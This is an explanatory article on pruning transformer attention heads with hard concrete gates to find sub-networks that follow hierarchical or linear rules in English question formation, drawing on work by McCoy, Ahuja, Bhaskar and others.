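# Pruning Transformers to Find Sub-networks That Generalise Differently

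## Two rules that fit the same training data

Pruning a neural network means switching off some of its parts. Engineers do this to make networks smaller and cheaper to run, and researchers do it to study what networks have learned. A researcher takes a trained transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), switches off some of its parts without changing its weights, and tests the sub-network that remains. This sub-network can behave quite differently from the full model.

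The method is most interesting when the training data leave open which rule a model should learn, which is nearly always the case. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and two rules that agree on every training example can still disagree on a new kind of sentence. Suppose pruning a model one way leaves a sub-network that follows a rule about sentence structure, and pruning it another way leaves one that follows a rule about word order. Concluding that the original model had learned both rules would take more evidence than it first seems.

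Much of the evidence comes from small artificial grammar tasks. They are very different from real language use, but the experimenter knows both rules exactly and can usually tell from a single word of output which rule a model has followed.

### English question formation

The best-studied task is turning a statement into a yes-or-no question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." English speakers form the question "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" by moving one auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does" or "do") to the front. The statement contains two auxiliaries, and two different rules lead to the correct choice of "does" over "do".

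The hierarchical rule uses the sentence's phrase structure and moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the subject is "my walrus" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does". The rule doesn't move "do", because it is in the relative clause "that do wait", inside the object. The linear rule uses only word order and moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Here that is also "does", so both rules give the same output.

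The two rules give different questions when the relative clause is attached to the subject, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", to the front and produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, the "does" that follows the full subject "my walrus who doesn't sing", and produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

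The two rules come from an old argument in linguistics. *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) recounts Noam Chomsky's argument that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules, yet all learners of English end up with the hierarchical one, so humans must have an innate bias towards rules of that type. Other linguists dispute the claim about what children hear. With a neural network, the experimenter controls the training data, and so can leave out every sentence that distinguishes the rules and then test which one the network has learned.

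### The data and the two scores

Training examples are ambiguous when both rules give the same answer on them. For question formation, McCoy and colleagues generated these examples from a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 68 words. The grammar produces sentences with a relative clause on the subject, on the object, or on neither.

The training set has 100,000 examples. In half of them, the model must turn a statement into a question. These statements have either no relative clause or one on the object, so both rules fit all 50,000 examples. In the other half, the model must copy the statement unchanged. A marker word after each statement indicates the task. The copying examples also include statements with a relative clause on the subject, so the model sees sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, but never sees their question forms.

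An experimenter can also favour one rule by adding disambiguating examples, on which the two rules give different answers. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) sets up the same contrast in ordinary text. It sorts Wikipedia sentences in English, German, Russian and Japanese by whether they support only the hierarchical rule or both rules, and builds an ambiguous corpus and a disambiguating corpus of equal size for each language.

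In-distribution accuracy is a trained model's accuracy on 1,000 new examples of the kinds seen in training, where the two rules give the same answers. Generalisation accuracy is its accuracy on 10,000 examples where the rules disagree and the hierarchical answer counts as correct. A model that follows the hierarchical rule therefore scores 100% on both, while one that follows the linear rule scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

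That clean 0% depends on which sentences are tested. McCoy and colleagues found that networks rarely got a whole question right on the unfamiliar sentences, because they cut the output short or confused similar words. So they scored only the first word, which for most models was one of the sentence's two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time. They left out sentences in which the two auxiliaries are the same word, since the first word would not show which rule the network had used. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, where a network could find the right one by matching it to the subject in number. This is why the examples use so much negation: "doesn't" and "does" are different words, but both are singular.

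A network that guessed among the four auxiliaries in the vocabulary (do, does, don't, doesn't) would score about 25%. A score near 0% is therefore evidence that the network follows a rule, though the wrong one for English. Generalisation accuracy on this task measures only the choice of auxiliary, so a high score is not evidence that the network can form the whole question. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found that a small standard transformer favoured the hierarchical rule in its first word but the linear rule when they scored the entire output.

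Tense reinflection is another common task. The model rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present, so "my zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("zebra"), while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun ("yaks") and gives "swim".

Simple agreement uses the same two rules but involves no rewriting or copying. The model trains on 50,000 present-tense sentences, and the test compares the probabilities it assigns to "swims" and "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks".

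### Attention heads and sub-networks

A transformer turns each word of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a step that processes every position separately. The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the current and earlier positions, mixes information from them in those proportions, and outputs a vector. Only the heads move information between positions, so any computation that relates an auxiliary to the words around it must use them. This makes them a natural place to look for either rule.

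The output of the heads does not replace the vector that entered the layer. The layer adds it to that vector, through what engineers call a residual connection. McCormick (2025) compares the arrangement to an assembly line, where each component reads what comes down the line and adds something to it. For a layer with eight heads, if x is the vector that comes in and a₁ to a₈ are the contributions of the heads, the attention step produces

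x + g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + g₈a₈

Each g is a gate on one head. In an ordinary model every g equals 1, and setting one to 0 switches off its head. This changes no weights, and the other heads in the layer compute exactly what they did before. The outputs of later layers change because the sum they receive lacks that head's term. If all eight gates are 0, the attention step adds nothing and x passes through unchanged.

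A mask is a list of on/off gates, one for each part of the model, and each mask defines one sub-network. The question-formation models of Ahuja and colleagues have six layers of eight heads, so a mask has 48 entries and there are 2⁴⁸ possible sub-networks, about 281 trillion. That is too many to test one by one, so researchers use an optimisation procedure that learns the mask from examples.

### Which rule do networks follow?

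McCoy and colleagues ran the test on recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state. They trained nine variants, each from 100 different random starts. On question formation, two variants leaned towards the hierarchical rule, six leaned towards the linear rule, and one failed even on familiar sentences. On tense reinflection, all nine followed the linear rule. Only a network that received the correct parse tree of every sentence, and whose computation was arranged along that tree, generalised hierarchically on both tasks.

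The other networks could also learn the hierarchical rule. When McCoy and colleagues added disambiguating examples to the training set, a plain recurrent network learned whichever rule the examples supported, with 100% first-word accuracy on question formation. The ambiguous data had therefore revealed a preference, and that preference was unstable. Copies of one variant that differed only in their random seed (which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples) scored anywhere from 17% to 90%.

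Transformers looked no better at first, and Petty and Frank (2021) titled their paper *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that such experiments had stopped too soon. The earlier work used early stopping, the common practice of ending training when accuracy on familiar sentences levels off. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps. Average generalisation accuracy on question formation rose from below 40% at the early-stopping point to nearly 90% by the end of training, and accuracy on tense reinflection rose from under 50% to nearly 80%.

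They named the delay structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for a network that starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. Among models of 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth made the shift most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Petty and Frank had used models of 1 to 3 layers.

Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the two sets of experiments also differed in their training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Nobody had singled out this difference before. Petty and Frank had trained their models to produce the question from the statement (sequence-to-sequence modelling). In the walrus example, that objective counts only the predictions of the question's ten tokens (words and punctuation marks). Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, in which the model predicts every token of both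 the statement and the question from the tokens before it.

To see whether this mattered, Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks: the three described above, German question formation, and turning active sentences into passive ones. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100% in almost every case. Only language modelling gave high generalisation accuracy on all five tasks. Its generalisation accuracy on English question formation averaged about 76% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

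The most telling comparison is with an objective that differs from language modelling only in that the model is trained to predict the question but not the statement before it. The model has the same design and reads in the same direction. On English question formation, this version's best average was 60%, with 12 layers, though three of its five runs generalised perfectly. On German questions and on passives, some versions of it did as well as language modelling. Predicting the statement too therefore seems to help a good deal but not to be strictly necessary.

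Depth and early stopping probably don't explain the failure of the sequence-to-sequence models by themselves. Ahuja and colleagues varied depth from 2 to 16 layers, along with the number of heads and the size of the vectors, and no setting brought the sequence-to-sequence models up to the language-modelling result on English questions. They also retrained a recurrent network as a language model, and it too generalised hierarchically on question formation. This suggests that the 2020 failures were partly due to the training objective, not just the architecture. Language models do show the delay that Murty and colleagues described, and Ahuja and colleagues observed it on all their tasks.

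Predicting every word may favour the hierarchical rule because a language model has to account for whole sentences, and a grammar with phrases may describe those more compactly than one without, even though moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule. Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea on simple agreement by writing grammars of both types and computing how probable each one is given the data, with a penalty for complexity. On a corpus with 120 sentence types, the phrase-based grammar had a log-probability of −1006, against −1235 for the word-order grammar (closer to zero is better), and transformers trained on that corpus generalised hierarchically. On a corpus with only 12 types, a much cruder grammar scored better than both, and transformers trained on that corpus scored about 50%, with no preference either way. This correlation across two corpora does not establish that the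 transformers compute anything like these grammars.

Which rule a model learns also depends on the training sentences, including those in the copying half. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept all the question examples but removed every copying example with a relative clause on the subject. None of their 50 training runs then learned the hierarchical rule, although in-distribution accuracy stayed at 100%.

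Results are weaker when the training text is more natural. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that transformers trained on as little as 10 million words, without direct evidence for the hierarchical rule, scored above chance overall. But on question formation their advantage over chance was mostly small, and with object relative clauses they were still close to chance at 100 million words.

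An average such as 76% can come from very different sets of models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 copies of each of their question-formation models. The three-layer copies clustered around 70%, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer copies scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Two models with the same design and training data can therefore follow opposite rules, even when both are perfect on familiar sentences.

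The same thing can happen within a single training run. In the runs of Murty and colleagues, accuracy on familiar sentences is perfect early, while generalisation accuracy is still low, which suggests that the model first follows something close to the linear rule and moves to the hierarchical rule later. Qin and colleagues found runs in which generalisation accuracy swings up and down for much of training while in-distribution accuracy stays constant. It would be odd for a network to unlearn one rule and build the other from scratch at every swing, so it may hold both rules throughout, with only the balance between them changing. The full model's accuracy cannot show whether it holds both, because it reflects whichever rule is dominant at the time.

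## How a pruning mask is learned

One way to avoid searching all 281 trillion sub-networks is to switch off one head at a time and keep the heads whose removal makes the model worse. This goes wrong when heads depend on each other. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has no effect because the other still does it, but removing both breaks the model. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites recent work by Nam and colleagues that found this general kind of dependence, in which a head's effect changes with its context. A search for a good mask therefore has to adjust all the gates together.

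The researcher first freezes the trained weights and gives each part a gate. An optimiser then trains the gates much as it would train weights. It calculates how a small change to each gate would change the loss (a number that is low when the outputs are good), adjusts every gate slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The researcher then rounds each gate to 0 or 1.

The loss alone gives little reason to close a gate, so the optimiser minimises a sum that also charges for every gate left open:

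loss + λ × (number of open gates)

Here λ is the penalty weight, the price of keeping one gate open.

### Why the gates are random during training

The optimiser can't minimise this sum directly, because it needs slopes and a count has none. Gates at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001 all count as open, so lowering a gate doesn't change the count until the gate reaches exactly 0, when the count drops by one. If the gates can only be 0 or 1, the loss has no slope either, because a gate can't change by a small amount.

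*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) makes each gate random and trains its probability of being nonzero. It replaces the count of nonzero gates in the penalty with the expected count, which is the sum of these probabilities. The probabilities vary smoothly with the gates' parameters, so this penalty has a useful gradient, which the raw count lacks.

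A plain coin flip for each gate would repair the penalty but not the loss, because the outcome of a flip still jumps between 0 and 1. Some methods estimate the slope from many random trials, and the estimates are very noisy. Others treat the jump as if it were smooth, and their slopes are biased. Louizos and colleagues instead drew each gate from what they called the hard concrete distribution, which is smooth in the middle but can also give exactly 0 or exactly 1. A computer draws a gate z as follows:

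u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, without reaching either end. The last line stretches that range slightly, to run from γ (just below 0) to ζ (just above 1), and then sets every value below 0 to exactly 0 and every value above 1 to exactly 1. The temperature β controls how strongly the draws concentrate near 0 and 1. The optimiser trains only log α, one number per gate, and a higher log α makes the gate more likely to be open.

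All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on log α. The computer can therefore hold u fixed and calculate how a small change in log α would change z, and through z the loss. A draw that lands in the clipped region gives no slope, but enough of the others do. The probability that a gate is not zero has an exact formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

### One gate in numbers

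Louizos and colleagues set β to 2/3, γ to −0.1 and ζ to 1.1, and these have become the usual values. For a gate with log α = 0, if u is 0.5, then s is 0.5 and the gate is half open. If u is 0.1, then s is about 0.036, which is stretched to −0.057 and clipped to 0, so the head is off for this draw. By symmetry, a u of 0.9 gives a gate of exactly 1.

The ratio −γ/ζ is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Its logarithm is −2.40, and multiplying by β gives −1.60. The sigmoid of 1.60 is about 0.83, which is the probability that this gate is not 0. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in about 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest.

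Ahuja and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.015 for their question-formation models. With that weight, our gate adds 0.015 × 0.83, or about 0.0125, to the sum. If the optimiser lowers log α to −3, the probability falls to about 0.20 and the penalty to about 0.003. This change lowers the sum if the loss rises by less than 0.0095, the amount by which the penalty falls.

A gate that is certain to be open adds the full penalty of 0.015. The loss in these experiments is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct auxiliary, so it rises by 0.015 when that probability falls from 100% to about 98.5%. Roughly, a head stays if switching it off would raise the loss by more than 0.015 on average, with the other heads as they are.

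### From random gates to a fixed sub-network

Louizos and colleagues pruned image classifiers, training the weights and gates together. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put the same gates on the attention heads of translation models. Nearly every gate ended up almost always 0 or almost always 1, although the penalty gives no direct reason for a gate to be fully open. They attributed this to the noise. A gate between these extremes scales its head's output by an amount that changes from one batch of examples to the next, which makes the output hard to use.

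Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 then changes little. Voita and colleagues set a gate to 1 if it was more likely to be exactly 1 than exactly 0. With the usual constants, this means that log α is above 0.

The models Voita and colleagues pruned had 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. On one English–Russian corpus, keeping 10 heads was enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard translation score. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. But they kept training the encoder's weights during pruning, so the surviving heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. Their result therefore shows how few heads a translation model needs, but not that the original model contained a four-head sub-network that could already translate.

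Ahuja and colleagues used the same method but froze the weights and trained only the 48 gates for 10,000 steps. The sub-network they found was therefore already present in the trained model.

With a fixed penalty weight, nobody knows in advance how many heads will survive. Some researchers prefer to set a target sparsity. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, replaced the fixed price with the term

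λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where t is the target sparsity and s the current one. While the optimiser lowers the total by moving the gates, it also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ in the opposite direction, to raise the total, so the pressure builds for as long as the search misses its target. The procedure was touchy: a learning rate wrong by a factor of three made it unstable. They also chose the rounding threshold to hit the target, and it came out at 0.5 for a sparsity of 50% and 0.35 for 70%.

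With a fixed penalty for each head kept, a head that matters enough stays. If the search has to reach a target sparsity instead, it must keep removing heads until it gets there, including heads that matter. So when a sub-network at 70% sparsity does badly on some kind of sentence, the full model may still have handled that kind well, using heads that the search removed only to meet the target.

The researcher also chooses which parts get a gate, what replaces a removed part, what the loss rewards, and which examples to use. Each choice influences the kind of sub-network the search finds.

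### Which parts get a gate

A finer mask lets a search reach more behaviours. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried several levels of detail on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They masked 72 matrices, each 768 by 768. One gate per matrix makes 72 gates, one per neuron about 55,000, and one per weight about 42 million.

A mask over single weights has millions of gates, so the search can find a sub-network that behaves in ways the full model never does. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar et al.) gives this as a reason for not masking single weights. In the extreme case, a mask can make an untrained, random network perform a task. Masking attention heads gives the search far less freedom, and researchers can inspect a head by looking at which words it attends to. But a head mask is coarser, so if one head contributes to both the hierarchical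 and the linear rule, the mask cannot keep one contribution and remove the other. Masking whole layers is coarser still.

A head's output goes to every later layer, but one later part may need it while another does not. Edge pruning, the method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), therefore gives each connection from an earlier part to a later one its own gate. It has to store each output separately, instead of adding them all into one running sum, so that each later part can receive its own mixture. This takes more memory, and the number of gates grows with the square of the number of parts.

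The method favours very sparse sub-networks. In one test, GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) had to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. Edge pruning kept 1.2% of the connections and stayed as close to the full model as an older search, which tests connections one at a time, did with 3.2%. Edge pruning also recovered exactly the correct connections in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. The correct connections are rarely known, so this is a useful check, although a compiled model of two or three layers is much tidier than a trained one.

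Bhaskar and colleagues also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The search kept 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million connections. This sub-network scored 79% and the full model 82%, but their answers matched on only 90% of the examples. A second search, on prompts that included worked examples, kept 1,464 connections, of which 653 were also in the first set, about 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance.

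### What takes the place of a removed part

Ahuja and colleagues replaced the output of a closed head with zero. This method, called zero ablation, is the simplest option, but later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training. Suppose one number in a head's output is always between 4.8 and 5.2, whatever the sentence. The later layers have adapted to a value near 5, so setting it to 0 could badly disrupt their computation, even though the number carried almost no information about the sentence.

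Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many examples, here 5. With a the head's output, ā its average and g its gate, the head contributes

ga + (1 − g)ā

What disappears is only the part that varies from sentence to sentence. *The Heuristic Core* uses this version, with averages over the training data.

Zero ablation tends to keep heads that only supply a steady background value as well as heads that carry information, while mean ablation lets the search drop the background heads. Removing a head by zero ablation also shifts the sum that later layers read, and the search could use this shift to push the model towards an answer. The resulting sub-network might then succeed partly because of the shift.

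Edge pruning uses a third kind of replacement. The researcher pairs each example with a corrupted copy, such as the same sentence with a different name, and a closed connection carries the value from the copy. Closing a connection preserves the information the two sentences share, so the search keeps the connections that carry the difference between them and can drop a connection that the task needs equally in both. The resulting sub-network therefore depends on how the researcher chose the pairs.

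### What the loss rewards

The most direct loss rewards correct answers. It doesn't require the sub-network to match the full model's behaviour, so the sub-network can do better than the full model. It is the loss to use when looking for a rule that the full model rarely follows.

In both of their papers, Bhaskar and colleagues instead train the mask to make the sub-network agree with the full model. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the sub-network's probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a model gives the linear answer on 70% of the sentences where the rules disagree. Under an agreement loss, the best sub-network gives the linear answer on those same sentences and the hierarchical answer on the rest, so it is a candidate description of what the model does. A loss based on correct answers would favour a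 sub-network that gives the hierarchical answer every time, which would show what some of the model's parts can do without the others.

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, compared six objectives for choosing which individual weights to keep in image classifiers. Agreement with the unpruned network was particularly effective, and objectives based on correct answers also did well. Trying to match the network's internal activations or gradients worked less well. However, Arora and Teuscher pruned early in training and then trained the remaining weights to the end, so their scores measure how well sub-networks learn rather than what a finished model has already learned.

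A loss can also reward wrong answers. To find a linear sub-network, Ahuja and colleagues rewarded correct answers on the training data and wrong answers on sentences where the rules disagree. The first requirement is essential because a broken model would meet the second. But the loss rewards any wrong word, not only the one the linear rule predicts, so a score of 0% is weaker evidence of that rule here than in an ordinary network, which was not selected for its errors. The sub-network could score 0% by producing an auxiliary that is not in the statement. Knowing which wrong words it produced would help show whether it follows the linear rule.

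The learned mask also depends on which part of the answer the loss covers. Ahuja and colleagues computed the pruning loss only on the first auxiliary of the question, so their search could prune heads that help to write the remaining words.

### Which examples the search uses

On ambiguous data, both rules give the correct answers, so a search for correct answers favours neither. It is likely to return a compressed copy of the model that keeps only as few heads as it needs to get the familiar sentences right. With examples on which the rules disagree, the search favours heads that produce the chosen rule's answers. The three pruning procedures of Ahuja and colleagues differ only in their data and in whether the loss rewards right or wrong answers.

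Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, show how much the choice of data for training a mask can matter. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "the child broke a cup on the table". The full model translated 99.9% of new sentences of this kind correctly, but only 47% of sentences in which such a phrase modified an indirect object. They then trained a mask on half of those harder sentences, and the resulting sub-network translated 91% of the other half correctly. For phrases that modified the subject, accuracy rose from 0% to 57%, with large differences between runs.

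Scores like these no longer measure generalisation in the usual sense, because the mask has learned from the new kind of sentence, even though the weights have not. Kumon and Yanaka also tested what the 91% sub-network relied on by erasing information about sentence structure from its internal vectors. They concluded that it used syntax but also a solution that did not depend on syntax, so selecting a sub-network for its answers on structurally new sentences had not guaranteed that it reached those answers through structure alone.

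A mask with many gates relative to the number of training examples can memorise the answers. Ahuja and colleagues used 100 sentences to find their hierarchical sub-network. A mask of 48 gates has little room to memorise 100 answers, whereas a mask with millions of gates has plenty. Testing on separate sentences, as Kumon and Yanaka did, detects memorisation, but not a mask that has learned the new task in a way that carries over to new examples.

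### Subnetwork probing

Researchers had already met this worry in probing, an older method in which they train a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to predict, say, each word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors presumably contain that information. But a powerful classifier may learn the task on its own, and a very weak one may miss information that the vectors hold in a complicated form.

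Cao and colleagues proposed pruning as a probe that learns less than a conventional one. Their method, subnetwork probing, freezes BERT's weights and trains hard concrete gates to find a sub-network that does the task. Because the search can only remove parts of the model, the hope is that whatever the sub-network does was already in the model. As a check, they also ran the search on copies of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should fail. The table gives their scores (out of 100) for a search over neurons and for a conventional probe with one hidden layer.

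| Task | Sub-network, trained BERT | Conventional probe, trained BERT | Sub-network, random BERT | Conventional probe, random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93 | 90 | 72 | 69 |
| Sentence structure (dependency parsing) | 87 | 77 | 40 | 43 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 88 | 85 | 31 | 53 |

On the trained model, the sub-network probe always scored higher than the conventional one, by ten points on sentence structure. The evidence that it learns less by itself is less consistent, and comes mostly from the task of finding names. On parts of speech, the sub-network probe scored slightly higher even on the random model. When Cao and colleagues kept BERT's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, the two probes scored almost the same on sentence structure, at about 54 each.

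A second argument is based on how much information each probe can add. A mask needs one bit per gate. With 72 gates, one for each matrix, the sub-network probe still did well on parts of speech and sentence structure, while the conventional probe got much worse when limited to about 20,000 bits. However, the 72 bits do not include the final classifier. BERT does not output parts of speech or parse trees, so both probes also needed a trained classifier to turn its vectors into labels.

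This problem does not arise in question formation, because the model already outputs words and Ahuja and colleagues had no classifier to train. Their finished mask adds at most 48 bits of information to what the model had learned.

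## Finding both rules inside one small language model

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether a model that mostly gives the wrong answer on unfamiliar sentences already contains the hierarchical rule. They used a question-formation model after 15,000 of its 300,000 training steps, when it had gone through the training set just over once at eight examples per step. The model was already reliable on familiar sentences, but it put the main clause's auxiliary first only 30% of the time on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

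They searched this model for a sub-network three times. Each time, they trained the model's 48 head gates for 10,000 steps, using zero ablation and computing the loss only on the question's first auxiliary.

### Three searches over the same 48 heads

Write L(train) for the average loss on the training data, and L(gen) for the average loss on 100 sentences from the generalisation set. In outline, the three searches minimise these sums:

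Train-prune: L(train) + 0.015 × (number of open gates)

Gen-prune: L(gen) + 0.015 × (number of open gates)

Train\Gen-prune: L(train) − L(gen) + 0.015 × (number of open gates)

Train-prune uses only ambiguous data, so Ahuja and colleagues expected a compressed copy of the full model.

Gen-prune looks for a hierarchical sub-network. It uses 100 sentences that all have a relative clause on the subject, so a mask can lower the loss only by making the main clause's auxiliary more likely in such sentences. The search does not use the training data.

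Train\Gen-prune (the backslash means subtracting one set from another) looks for a linear sub-network. The minus sign before L(gen) rewards wrong answers on the 100 sentences, while L(train) is meant to preserve the answers to familiar sentences.

That minus sign rewards the search for wrong answers on the unfamiliar sentences, and the reward can grow without limit, whereas the loss on familiar sentences can't fall below zero. Each loss is a negative logarithm, so if the probability of the hierarchical answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, L(gen) rises by 4.6. Letting the probability of the right auxiliary on familiar sentences fall from 100% to 50% adds only 0.69 to the loss there. In principle, the search could ruin the model's performance on familiar sentences to make its errors on the others more confident, so its result means little without the in-distribution score.

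| | What the search rewards | In-distribution accuracy | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (no search) | about 100% | 30% |
| Train-prune | Right answers on training data | about 100% | 23% |
| Gen-prune | Right answers on 100 generalisation sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Train\Gen-prune | Right answers on training data, wrong answers on 100 generalisation sentences | 100% | 0% |

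Train-prune closed about 80% of the gates, leaving roughly ten heads, and the sub-network performed as well as the full model on familiar sentences. Its generalisation accuracy fell by seven points, so some of the removed heads, though not needed for familiar sentences, had been contributing to hierarchical answers on unfamiliar ones. Switching off most of a model's heads therefore does not by itself make the model hierarchical, which makes Train-prune a useful comparison for Gen-prune.

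Surprisingly, Gen-prune found a part of the model that, with the same weights, gave the hierarchical answer on all the test sentences, though the full model gave it on fewer than a third. The search used only 100 sentences and the test set has 10,000, so any overlap could account for at most one percentage point of the score. On networks with random weights, none of the three searches found a part that did better than guessing.

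An invented example shows how a model can improve when it loses parts. Suppose that on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", one group of heads adds 2 to the model's score for "does", and another group adds 3 to its score for "doesn't". The full model then outputs "doesn't", the linear answer. With the second group switched off, it outputs "does". On "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", both groups raise the score for "does", so the full model and either group alone give the right answer.

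A model built this way would produce the pattern in the table, but so could a model whose two sub-networks share some heads. For example, the model must locate auxiliaries to apply either rule, so a head that helps with this could belong to both sub-networks.

Earlier work had already hinted that a network can hold information that its answers don't reflect. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained recurrent networks on an earlier version of the task. One type of network followed the linear rule, putting the first auxiliary at the front nearly every time. Yet a simple classifier could identify the main clause's auxiliary, which the hierarchical rule needs, from the vector in which the network had stored the sentence.

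Gen-prune goes further because its sub-network outputs the auxiliary directly, with no extra classifier. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the model contains sub-networks "implementing different generalization behaviors", and called the Train\Gen-prune sub-network behaviourally equivalent to the linear rule. But they measured accuracy on two sets of sentences. Inferring a rule from that accuracy requires further argument, which is stronger for some of their sub-networks than for others.

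### What a score of 100% leaves open

Ahuja and colleagues discuss shortcuts mainly for the verb-agreement tasks. For question formation, readers have to work them out from how the data are built.

A sub-network that always moves the last auxiliary would score 100% on the generalisation set without using phrase structure. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the last auxiliary is "does", which is also the main clause's auxiliary. The same is true of every sentence with a relative clause on the subject but none on the object. Gen-prune's loss covers only sentences of this kind, so it would not penalise such a sub-network.

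In-distribution accuracy exposes this rule, because a sub-network that moved the last auxiliary would fail on familiar sentences whose two auxiliaries are different words. In "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", for example, the last auxiliary is "do", and moving it gives the wrong question. The Gen-prune sub-network also got the familiar sentences right, which is more impressive than it looks in the table because the search did not reward accuracy on them.

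When Ahuja and colleagues trained a model on extra examples that only the linear rule fits, Gen-prune sometimes found sub-networks with higher generalisation accuracy but very low in-distribution accuracy. They did not count these sub-networks as hierarchical.

Perfect scores on both sets don't exclude other rules. As DuSell and Cotterell point out, the hierarchical and linear rules are only two of many that could fit the training data. Another is to move the first auxiliary unless "who" or "that" appears before it, and in that case to move the second. In the familiar statements that the model must turn into questions, no relative clause comes before the first auxiliary, so this rule correctly moves the first one. When the subject has a relative clause, "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, so the rule skips the auxiliary inside the clause and correctly moves the second.

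This rule consists of a cue word and a count up to two. It works because the sentences are simple. In the 2018 version of the grammar, McCoy and colleagues never put one relative clause inside another and allowed each noun phrase at most one modifier. If the later dataset has the same limits, a relative clause on the subject contains exactly one auxiliary, so the second auxiliary is always the right one.

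A sentence with a nested relative clause would distinguish the two rules. In "My walrus who doesn't like the dogs that do wait does move", the hierarchical rule moves "does" and the counting rule moves "do". Passing this test would be better evidence that a sub-network uses phrase structure than correctly handling another thousand sentences without nesting. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model has never seen a nested relative clause and might fail for that reason alone.

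Inspecting the surviving heads may not settle the matter either. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 79 question-formation models, each with six layers of eight heads. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers regularly gave substantial attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. These models generalised hierarchically more often than the rest, so the heads look like obvious candidates for implementing the hierarchical rule.

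Li and colleagues then disabled the pattern by replacing the attention of these heads with its average over many sentences, or by spreading it evenly over the words. Generalisation accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect, so the models evidently didn't depend on the pattern.

The criterion Li and colleagues used to find the heads is also ambiguous. They applied it to familiar sentences, where the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that simply attends to the first auxiliary would also meet it.

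### Choosing the auxiliary and moving it

To move an auxiliary, the model must put the right one at the front and omit it from its original position. First-word accuracy and the pruning loss both measure only the choice of auxiliary.

A network can put the correct auxiliary at the front of a question without deleting it from its old position. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues looked at the full questions produced by 100 networks of the type that most often chose the main clause's auxiliary. In 48% of all outputs, the network put the second auxiliary, the correct one, at the front. That 48% was made up of 3% in which it also deleted that auxiliary from its old position, 24% in which it deleted the first auxiliary instead, and 21% in which it deleted nothing.

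In the walrus sentence, copying the second auxiliary to the front and deleting the first one gives "Does my walrus who sing does move?" The first word follows the hierarchical rule, but the gap is where the linear rule would leave it. A network that produces such a question is scored as correct on the first word.

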